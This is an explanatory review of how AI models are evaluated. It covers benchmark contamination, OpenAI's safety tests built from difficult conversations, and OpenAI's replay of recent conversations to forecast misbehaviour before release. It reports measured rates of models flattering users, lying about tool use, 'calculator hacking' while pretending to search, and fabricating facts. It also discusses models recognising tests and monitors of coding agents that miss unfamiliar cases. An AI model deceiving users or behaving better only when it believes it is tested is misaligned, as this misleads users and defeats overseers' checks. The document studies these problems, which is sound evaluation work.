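Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, use a similar process for SWE-bench-Live, which started with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects. They planned to update it monthly. An AI agent installs each project and can use only package versions that existed at the time of the original code, because a newer version could break the project and cause failures that would be wrongly attributed to the model under test. The team also runs the tests several times and drops tasks with inconsistent results.

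Whether a test set is fresh depends on the model being tested. Under Jarmak's rule, a task is eligible for a model only if it first became public after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. For a model with a June 2025 cutoff, an issue from August qualifies but one from May does not, even if both entered the benchmark in September. The first release of SWE-bench-Live covers issues from January 2024 to April 2025, so all of it could be fresh for a model whose data ended in 2023, but none of it could be for one whose data ended in mid-2025.

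Publication can speed up this ageing. Badertdinov and colleagues released their tasks partly as training material for coding agents, and the release includes the 294 benchmark tasks. The benchmark is useless for testing a model trained on the full collection, whatever the tasks' dates. A model's stated cutoff may also be misleading, because developers do not always say whether later fine-tuning used newer data.

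### How much of a gap is contamination?

Models usually score lower on fresh tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that the same combinations of model and scaffold consistently did worse on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench, and suggested that models may be overfitting to the older test. Jarmak cites a 2025 comparison by Prathifkumar and colleagues in which models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on tasks from other popular Python projects, and about six times as well at finding the files that needed changing.

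These gaps do not measure contamination, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. GPT-4o scored twice as high on SWE-bench Verified as on SWE-bench, although both sets came from the same 12 projects and were equally old. A model could therefore score half as high on a fresh set without human screening as on SWE-bench Verified, even if it had seen neither. The newer projects may also be less familiar to the models or harder to install. A model that knows Django well has an advantage on Django issues, even those reported yesterday.

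Researchers can narrow the possibilities by building a new test set to match the old one. For a popular test of school arithmetic, a team wrote new private questions in the same style. Jarmak reports that the largest drop in accuracy was 8 percentage points, while Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, report 13%. Many leading models showed little or no drop. In a similar study of a question-answering test, Haimes and colleagues required the new questions to pass four statistical checks of similarity, and some of the 20 models still scored up to 16 points lower on them. The gap varied too much between models for any single correction to make a leaderboard accurate.

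*LiveCodeBench* (2024) is a growing collection of shorter programming problems, each with a release date, so researchers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Some families of models scored substantially lower on problems released after their cutoffs. If the problems had become harder in a certain month, all the models' scores should have dropped then. Drops that follow each model's own cutoff are much harder to explain by difficulty, provided that the stated cutoffs are accurate.

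### What the old tests still measure

Al-Lawati and colleagues object that constant updating leaves no consistent baseline for tracking progress. An auditor comparing an old model with a new one can use only tasks that appeared after the later of their two cutoffs, since those are new to both models, and there may be few of them. A smaller version of SWE-bench-Live takes 50 tasks from each month, and a score of 50% on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

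A fixed test set can still rank systems correctly after its scores have stopped being accurate. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for years, following the original procedure as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting through reuse of the original test set was not the main cause of the drop.

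Limited evidence suggests that rankings are similarly stable in coding. The OpenHands scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on SWE-bench-Live, a result that Zhang and colleagues describe as consistent with the rankings on SWE-bench Verified. But there is less reason to expect stable rankings among language models. Most of the ImageNet models were trained on the same images, while each language model developer assembles its own training data. One model may therefore have seen far more of a test than another, which can change their order.

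For *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a private bank of about 220,000 Chinese-language exam questions and gave each model a different random selection of 1,000. They compared the resulting ranking of six models with the rankings from two public tests. C-Eval ranked 26.7% of model pairs in the opposite order, and AGIEval 13.3%. The researchers attribute these reversals to contamination of the public tests.

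Six models make only 15 pairs, so these percentages represent four and two reversals, respectively. In five of these six reversals, the models were less than 1.5 points apart on the private questions, and a small difference in the content of the tests could have changed their order. The private bank also did not replicate either public test, whereas the new ImageNet set was a replication of the old one.

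The link to contamination is also weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They measured exposure by asking models to fill in missing parts of questions, and say that the two models C-Eval overrated most had the highest completion rates. Claude Sonnet 4 did complete the most C-Eval questions, 224 out of 1,000. But Doubao-1.5-Pro, the other supposedly overrated model, completed 117, fewer than the 136 completed by DeepSeek-V3, which C-Eval ranked two places lower than the private test did. Claude Sonnet 4 also completed 179 of the private questions, so a high count does not by itself prove that a model has seen a test. The team has since published the entire question bank, so future models may train on it.

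## OpenAI's safety tests built from difficult conversations

In July 2025, seven months before it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI began replacing one of its own saturated safety tests, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation. The test is a set of requests for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. A language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that do not break the relevant policy, so 1.000 is perfect. OpenAI publishes the scores in system cards, the documents in which it describes a new model's safety tests.

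All three models in OpenAI's card for GPT-4.5 had already scored 0.98 or 0.99 on an earlier version of the test. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent scored 1.000 in six of eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two, which left almost no room for a safer model to score higher. OpenAI introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, in the same card and published results on both sets for a few weeks.

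OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, gives results for four models on both sets. These are the scores for requests for help with illicit acts.

| Model | Violent, Standard set | Violent, Production Benchmarks | Nonviolent, Standard set | Nonviolent, Production Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.000 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 0.692 |
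| gpt-oss-20b | 1.000 | 0.744 | 0.983 | 0.656 |
| o4-mini | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.991 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.633 | 0.983 | 0.573 |

All four models scored a perfect 1.000 for violent acts on the old set. On the new set, GPT-4o failed about 37% of the time and o4-mini about 16%. No formula can convert the old scores into new ones, because four models with the same old score got four different new scores.

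### How OpenAI chose the conversations

The Production Benchmarks consist of conversations in several languages, most with many turns. The model under test writes the next reply in each conversation, and the grader labels that reply. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that it had built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. The conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies by past models.

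The tests therefore partly measure whether a new model can recover from a predecessor's mistakes. In real use, the new model would have written the earlier replies itself, and a safer model would get into such conversations less often.

In its system cards from the summer of 2025, OpenAI described the test conversations as representative of production data, but also warned that the set was designed to be hard. From November it called them "challenging examples from production data" and added that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for harassment on this set, a failure rate of 17.8%. By using the new model to replay recent conversations, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.056% of turns in ordinary use would break the harassment policy, roughly one three-hundredth of the rate on the difficult set.

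The programmer Simon Willison found the November card somewhat frustrating because it relied on an internal benchmark. Keeping the conversations private limits contamination but prevents outsiders from checking whether the set has changed.

### One model's scores in three cards

Something seems to have changed. OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.1 Thinking in November 2025, a month later in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, and again in April 2026 with GPT-5.5.

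| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking, April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit acts | 0.860 | 0.856 (all illicit acts) | 0.990 | 0.993 |
| Violence | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Harassment | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.706 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.839 | 0.824 | 0.808 | 0.868 |

In the April table, GPT-5.5 fails 15.4% of the time on violence and GPT-5.1 Thinking fails 20.0%, so the newer model does better. Comparing GPT-5.5 with the older model's November score of 7.0% would wrongly suggest that failures had more than doubled. For nonviolent illicit acts, failures fell from 1.0% to 0.7% within the April table, but a comparison across cards would suggest a fall from 14.0%.

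OpenAI does not explain these shifts. For violence, the most likely cause is a change in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives later scores for the Instant versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the faster models in each family. Between December and the spring, the violence scores of both Instant models and both Thinking models fell by 8 to 18 percentage points. Separate updates to the four models would be unlikely to lower all four scores. OpenAI could have added conversations, replaced the grader or tightened the policy that the grader applies, but it is impossible to tell which from the published scores.

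Some changes are documented. In December OpenAI reported a single category for illicit acts, which it split again by April. In May 2026 it merged hate with harassment and renamed the violence category "gore", but said the new name did not alter the evaluation. It also changed the format of its tests for mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that a simulated user now responds to the model, and that the tests score every reply in the conversation instead of only the last one.

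The grader can also be wrong about individual cases. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score for hate to requests to translate text containing forbidden content, which its policies allow. Some differences between scores may also be due to chance. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published a score of 0.795 for o4-mini on threatening hate. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 0.724 for the same model.

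The model used for comparison may have changed since launch. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from those published at launch. It gave the same warning in its card for o3 and o4-mini. Sometimes the difference is large. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, to respond better to people in distress. On the mental health test, the August version scored 0.251 and the October version 0.944. GPT-5.1 Instant then scored 0.883, much better than the August version but worse than the October one.

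By August 2026 OpenAI had strengthened its warning. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's card for an update of that model, states that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

### What selecting past failures does to a comparison

Choosing cases because a model failed them creates a further problem, even if the cases and the grader never change. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so some of the collected failures happened by chance.

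Suppose an auditor has 10,000 prompts. On 9,900 of them the model fails 0.5% of the time, and on the other 100 it fails half the time. One run produces about 50 failures from the large group and 50 from the small one, roughly 100 in all. The auditor saves those 100 prompts as a test set. When the unchanged model answers them again, the expected number of failures is

50 × 0.005 + 50 × 0.5 = 25.25

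or about 25%. In the run that selected the prompts, the failure rate was 100% by definition. If the auditor used that as the "before" figure, a new model identical to the old one would appear to have eliminated three-quarters of the failures.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases selected for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again. The auditor can reduce it by running the model twice and keeping only the prompts the model fails both times. In this example, about 25 prompts would remain, nearly all from the difficult group. On a third run, the failure rate for these prompts would still drop from 100% to about 50% with no change in the model.

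Rerunning the old model on the finished set before comparing it with the new model removes the false improvement, because both then fail about 25% of the time.

OpenAI's system cards appear to avoid the crudest form of the error, which is to score older models on the replies that led OpenAI to select the conversations. Older models scored that way should get close to zero, and almost all of their scores are far higher. OpenAI also states that the comparison figures come from the latest versions, which implies new runs. In May 2026 OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant using an exact paired McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which one model passes and the other fails. The test requires results from both models on the same prompts. The new model did significantly worse on gore (0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (0.857 to 0.806), while a fall from 0.904 to 0.827 on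 hate could have been chance.

But OpenAI does not seem to rerun every older model for every card. GPT-5.1 Instant's scores in December 2025 match those from November to three decimal places in all nine categories that kept their names. Models' scores vary from run to run, so OpenAI probably copied these. For a separate test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), it said it took one older model's score from the previous card. Copying a score does not bring back regression to the mean if OpenAI measured it after choosing the prompts. But a copied score is misleading if the test set or the grader has changed since, and the cards do not mark which scores are new.

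Rerunning the old model also leaves a bias in favor of the new one. Suppose a new model has the same overall failure rate as the old one across the 10,000 prompts, but a different 100 prompts are difficult for it. On the set collected from the old model's failures, the old model fails about 25% of the time and the new one less than 1%, because the set contains the prompts that are difficult for the old model and hardly any that are difficult for the new one.

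A test set built from past failures is therefore good at showing whether developers have fixed known problems but poor at finding new ones. To compare two models fairly, an auditor could collect failures from both, or choose prompts without looking at how either model answered. OpenAI does not say which models' failures supplied each conversation, so nobody outside the company can work out how much the selection favours its newer models. The declines in GPT-5.5 Instant's scores are more informative because this bias would normally favour the newer model.

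### Sycophancy in a fixed set and in live use

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 contains two measurements of a reduction in sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. One comes from a fixed test set and the other from real users. OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o that spring because it was too sycophantic, and trained GPT-5 to be less so.

For the offline measurement, OpenAI gave the models a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could elicit a sycophantic reply. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, and gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, scored 0.052, a reduction of 64%. For the online measurement, OpenAI graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, in which different users receive different models over the same period. Sycophancy was 69% less prevalent with gpt-5-main than with the latest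 GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less prevalent among paid users.

The percentages measure different things, although they look similar. The offline score depends on which messages OpenAI put in the set and how many of each kind. The online figure weights each kind of request by how often it occurs in real use, which is one reason free and paid users could see different reductions from the same model. In a live conversation, users also react to what the model says, so two models that start with the same request may soon be answering different ones.

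The two results also don't show how common sycophancy is, because OpenAI selected the offline messages and published the online result only as a relative change. A 69% fall could be from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%.

Still, the agreement in direction is useful evidence. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so an improvement on a similar offline test could partly reflect training to score well with the grader on that kind of conversation. The A/B test shows that the improvement carried over to real requests. Because the two groups used ChatGPT at the same time, the test also avoids confusing changes in the system with changes in its inputs, which is a problem when comparing logs from different months. However, if OpenAI used the same grader for both measurements, the grader's errors could affect both.

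Offline and online results sometimes disagree. In November 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking on the difficult conversations about emotional reliance (0.785 against 0.812), while OpenAI found an improvement in live use with high statistical confidence. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in self-harm tests with simulated users, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies during online tests. The online tests could have missed an increase, because such replies are so rare and A/B tests so small that OpenAI had earlier described its online estimates for sensitive conversations as having wide error bars.

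A fixed set can also reveal a problem that doesn't show up in an overall rate from live use. In A/B tests before release, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI also asked both models questions about images that it had removed, and counted an attempt to answer as deception. When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking failed 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI attributed this partly to the newer model prioritizing the format instruction over saying that it had no image.

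## OpenAI's replay of recent conversations with an unreleased model

Scores on OpenAI's difficult conversations do not show how often a problem will occur in ordinary use. A developer usually has to release the model and then sample the log to find that out. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast the rate before release, using a method they call deployment simulation. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply in each, and used the share of bad replies as the forecast. All eleven researchers work at OpenAI, which also owns the models, the conversations and the graders, so this is a developer's assessment of its own method.

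### The five steps

Each step keeps some parts of the measurement fixed and renews others.

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest. These cases are fresh, and nobody has selected them for difficulty.
2. The new model writes the next reply. Only this reply is new. The earlier turns, including the old model's replies, stay as they were.
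3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list. The list can still grow at this point.
4. OpenAI freezes the list and the grader's instructions for each category. The share of new replies that the grader flags in a category is the forecast for that category.
5. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of real conversations with the new model. The conversations are fresh again, but the categories and the grading stay frozen, so a gap between forecast and outcome cannot come from a change of grader.

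As with the difficult conversations, the new model continues exchanges that its predecessor began. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

### How OpenAI tested the forecasts

The study's 1.3 million conversations came from four deployments: roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern either content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate, or conduct in sensitive conversations, such as encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as lying about tool use.

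OpenAI also left out conversations from its own employees and from Codex, its coding agent. The forecasts therefore miss much of the agentic work people do with these models.

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. OpenAI made these after the release, but the outcomes could not have influenced them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, describes them simply as pre-registered.

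OpenAI compared the forecasts with two baselines. One used its difficult prompts, which cover nine of the 20 categories. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

### Did the forecasts get the direction right?

In the nine categories with difficult prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Over all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of that size.

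Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model failed any prompt in that category, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. If small changes count as well, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the difficult prompts 16 times, but without extremism the simulation's score is 17 out of 24 and the difficult prompts' is 16. Much of the simulation's advantage therefore comes from one category in which the fixed test could not distinguish the models. The simulation also had little evidence in that category, because its rate of extremism never exceeded 2 per 100,000 replies.

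Before a release, a developer has only the forecasts and can't know which real changes will be large. By the paper's rounded figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× twelve times in these nine categories. Of those twelve forecasts, ten got the direction right, but the real change was that large in only seven cases. For GPT-5.2, for example, the simulation predicted a fall of more than 80% in unsafe replies about self-harm, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0 per 100,000.

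### Did they get the rates right?

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000. The first column of figures is also the forecast that assumes no change.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | Difficult prompts' estimate for GPT-5.4 | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
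| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | none | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | none | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | none | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues measure forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across its forecasts, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

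The correlation between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 across 60 pairs of category and deployment. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have one. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

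The registered test used a stricter score, the log loss. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the observed one, the loss is

−[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and it is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was higher. To judge significance, Williams and colleagues reversed the sign of the difference between the two forecasts in every possible combination of categories. About 66% of the combinations gave an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it beat assuming no change.

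This score gives common misbehaviour the most weight. The simulation did worse on average because it badly underestimated the rate of fabricated facts, while GPT-5.2's rate was close to the outcome. Without that category, the simulation would have had the better average score.

The p-values also changed as Williams and colleagues revised the work.

| Version of the analysis | Simulation against no change | Simulation against difficult prompts |
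|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, outcomes unseen | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| After corrections, outcomes seen | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The corrections fixed two mistakes, an error in the code for the difficult prompts' estimates and a wrong figure for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts (74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7). Both had made the simulation look better. Williams and colleagues reported the corrections and do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made entirely before the release did not significantly beat either rival.

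The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This way of dividing the categories favours the simulation, since a no-change forecast is by definition off by at least 1.5× in the first group. The simulation is still worth running even if its average score is no better, because it can give advance warning of a change, which a no-change forecast never can. For example, GPT-5.4 lied about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly.

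### What difficult prompts can predict

To turn scores on the difficult prompts into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

Each line has two unknowns and is fitted to only three points, so a single point can shift it a lot. GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.2, so the line predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, barely lower than before. Developers had apparently fixed the known failures but done little about the others.

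The difficult prompts can also exaggerate a real improvement. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, failures on the hate prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000. For sexual content, the prompts and the simulation both predicted an improvement in GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose by two-thirds.

### Old conversations or an unrealistic test environment?

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a fall, but the rate tripled.

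Such an error can arise because users have changed or because the test environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes after the release by adding a third measurement. They had GPT-5.4 redo the last reply in its own real conversations, which gives three rates to compare:

- GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the original forecast
- GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations
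- GPT-5.4 in real use

The first two rates come from the same model in the same test environment, so a difference between them must come from the conversations. The last two involve the same model and the same kind of conversation, so a difference there comes from the test environment. Multiplying the two ratios gives the total error:

forecast ÷ observed = (forecast ÷ own replay) × (own replay ÷ observed)

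The two ratios can partly cancel, for example if old conversations make the forecast too low and the environment makes it too high. The environment contributed more than the old conversations to the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5×. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools also matter, because a web search today does not return what it returned in March. Developers can work on both problems, but they cannot collect conversations that users have not had yet.

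The error from using old conversations may not stay small. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products, and only about six weeks separated the two samples. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities changed suddenly. New tools, world events and privacy rules about which conversations OpenAI may use could also make the old sample less representative.

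### How recent should the sample be?

Williams and colleagues sampled from the whole of each deployment, which covers more kinds of use and smooths out seasonal changes. They later suspected that sampling from the latest weeks would have been better. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, but in the top quarter of the range the changes between models were larger.

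OpenAI updated its system prompts during the deployments, which confounds this result. If an update caused a change in a given week, more recent conversations would help only if the replay also used the updated prompt. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5.4, whose sample spans just two weeks. The advice to use recent logs is plausible but untested, because the analysis compares weekly rates and does not compare forecasts from recent weeks with forecasts from a longer period.

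### A frozen public log for outside auditors

Outside auditors cannot sample ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrote the last reply in 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations, a difference too large to be chance. When two models were compared within a category, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

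With two more models included, Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat rates and real rates had a correlation of 0.65. About 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. An auditor who measures 10 cases per 100,000 on WildChat should allow for a true rate from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. With estimates this rough, the auditor can tell common problems from rare ones but can't check whether a developer has met a target.

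WildChat revealed a new problem even though its original replies came from much older models. GPT-5.1 was the first model to use calculator hacking, and it did so about as often on WildChat as in real use. WildChat is weak on agentic work, and its conversations are short. About 67% of those sampled have two user messages or fewer, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually cannot see a model's private reasoning either, and OpenAI's grader relies on it to detect deception. Without this reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, an increase that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty.

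Auditors can give the same conversations from a frozen public log to models from different developers, which is an advantage over a company's own logs. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 conversations and 15 models from four companies, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare their ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

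This agreement is hard to interpret. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency that also appears in high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge could favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

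WildChat gives outside auditors an inexpensive way to compare models on ordinary chat and find problems worth investigating. The error figures cover models up to GPT-5.4 and come from checks against OpenAI's private data. They may not hold for other companies' models, whose users may differ from the ChatGPT users in WildChat. The errors will probably grow as use moves further from that of 2023 and 2024, and only a developer can measure by how much. Developers can also train on WildChat because it is public. Outsiders cannot repeat the main study without private logs, and no independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026.

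### Finding misbehaviour that is not on the list

The third step, the search for new misbehaviour, has succeeded once so far. Williams and colleagues audited a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found calculator hacking, a finding that would have alerted OpenAI before the release. It was an easy case because calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misbehaviour in any of the deployments.

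For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new type of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues calculate that any new type occurring in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times in their sample, and they assume that the audit finds every type that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking shows how an unrealistic environment can cause such a search to miss a new type before release. If it had first arisen in GPT-5.4, its simulated rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would have been below the threshold, although its real rate was twelve times the threshold.

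A related test gives some idea of how well automated graders handle unfamiliar cases. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI removed one category at a time from the instructions of the monitor that checks its coding agents, then had the monitor grade examples from that category. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half reached level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly review levels 3 and 4, so they might not have seen most of these cases.

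OpenAI does not expect the replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends adversarial tests for such rare risks.

### Do models recognise the replay as a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues used three measures of test recognition to compare GPT-5.2's real conversations, replays of those conversations, and six groups of traditional tests, including SWE-bench and tests designed to provoke scheming.

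| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6× of real use | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning concerns how others will grade or oversee it | 0.12% | within 2.6× of real use | 0.84% to 76.0% |

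The separate GPT-5.2 calls mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`. Some real conversations look like tests because users are trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. In a forum discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one commenter said that models also mention tests when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, which happens in real use too.

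The comparison does not include OpenAI's difficult conversations, and OpenAI says that its tests drawn from real traffic are not recognisable in the way artificial tests are. Lower recognition is therefore a reason to prefer the replay to artificial tests, but not necessarily to the difficult conversations.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases and online services. Those systems have usually changed since the original task, and an unreleased model with access to the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

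Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, all of them tasks for which the company still had the complete code. GPT-5.4 played the part of the tools and GPT-5.5 that of the new agent. To make its responses realistic, the simulator could use

- the original run, so that it could return the same result if the new agent made the same call
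- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to online services.

GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions of each task in random order and had to pick the real one. With none of these aids, it mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks this way, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones, which is better evidence that the forecasts are usable. But the aids help less when a new model approaches a task very differently from the old one, which a more capable model is more likely to do.

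### Forecasts since the study

A forecast is most useful if the developer later publishes the outcome. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company could not fairly check these forecasts because it had changed the simulation so much that the real rates were no longer comparable. OpenAI therefore did not meet the fifth step's requirement to keep measurements frozen.

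In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 bad replies per 100,000 in the harassment category for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its new models, but found no significant difference in harassment between simulations of the two models. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement therefore probably comes from the new way of measuring.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared two simulations, in which GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 replayed the same kind of GPT-5.5 conversations in the same environment. Any bias that affects both models equally cancels out of the ratio between their results. Before the release, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and compared the results with real use, finding a median error of 1.2×. This check measures only the environment, but a developer can use it to learn in advance which forecasts to distrust, and it might have exposed the problem with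 calculator hacking.

OpenAI forecast a rise of about 40% in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a similar fall in bad replies about mental health. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real change, testing at this level would produce one false positive on average.

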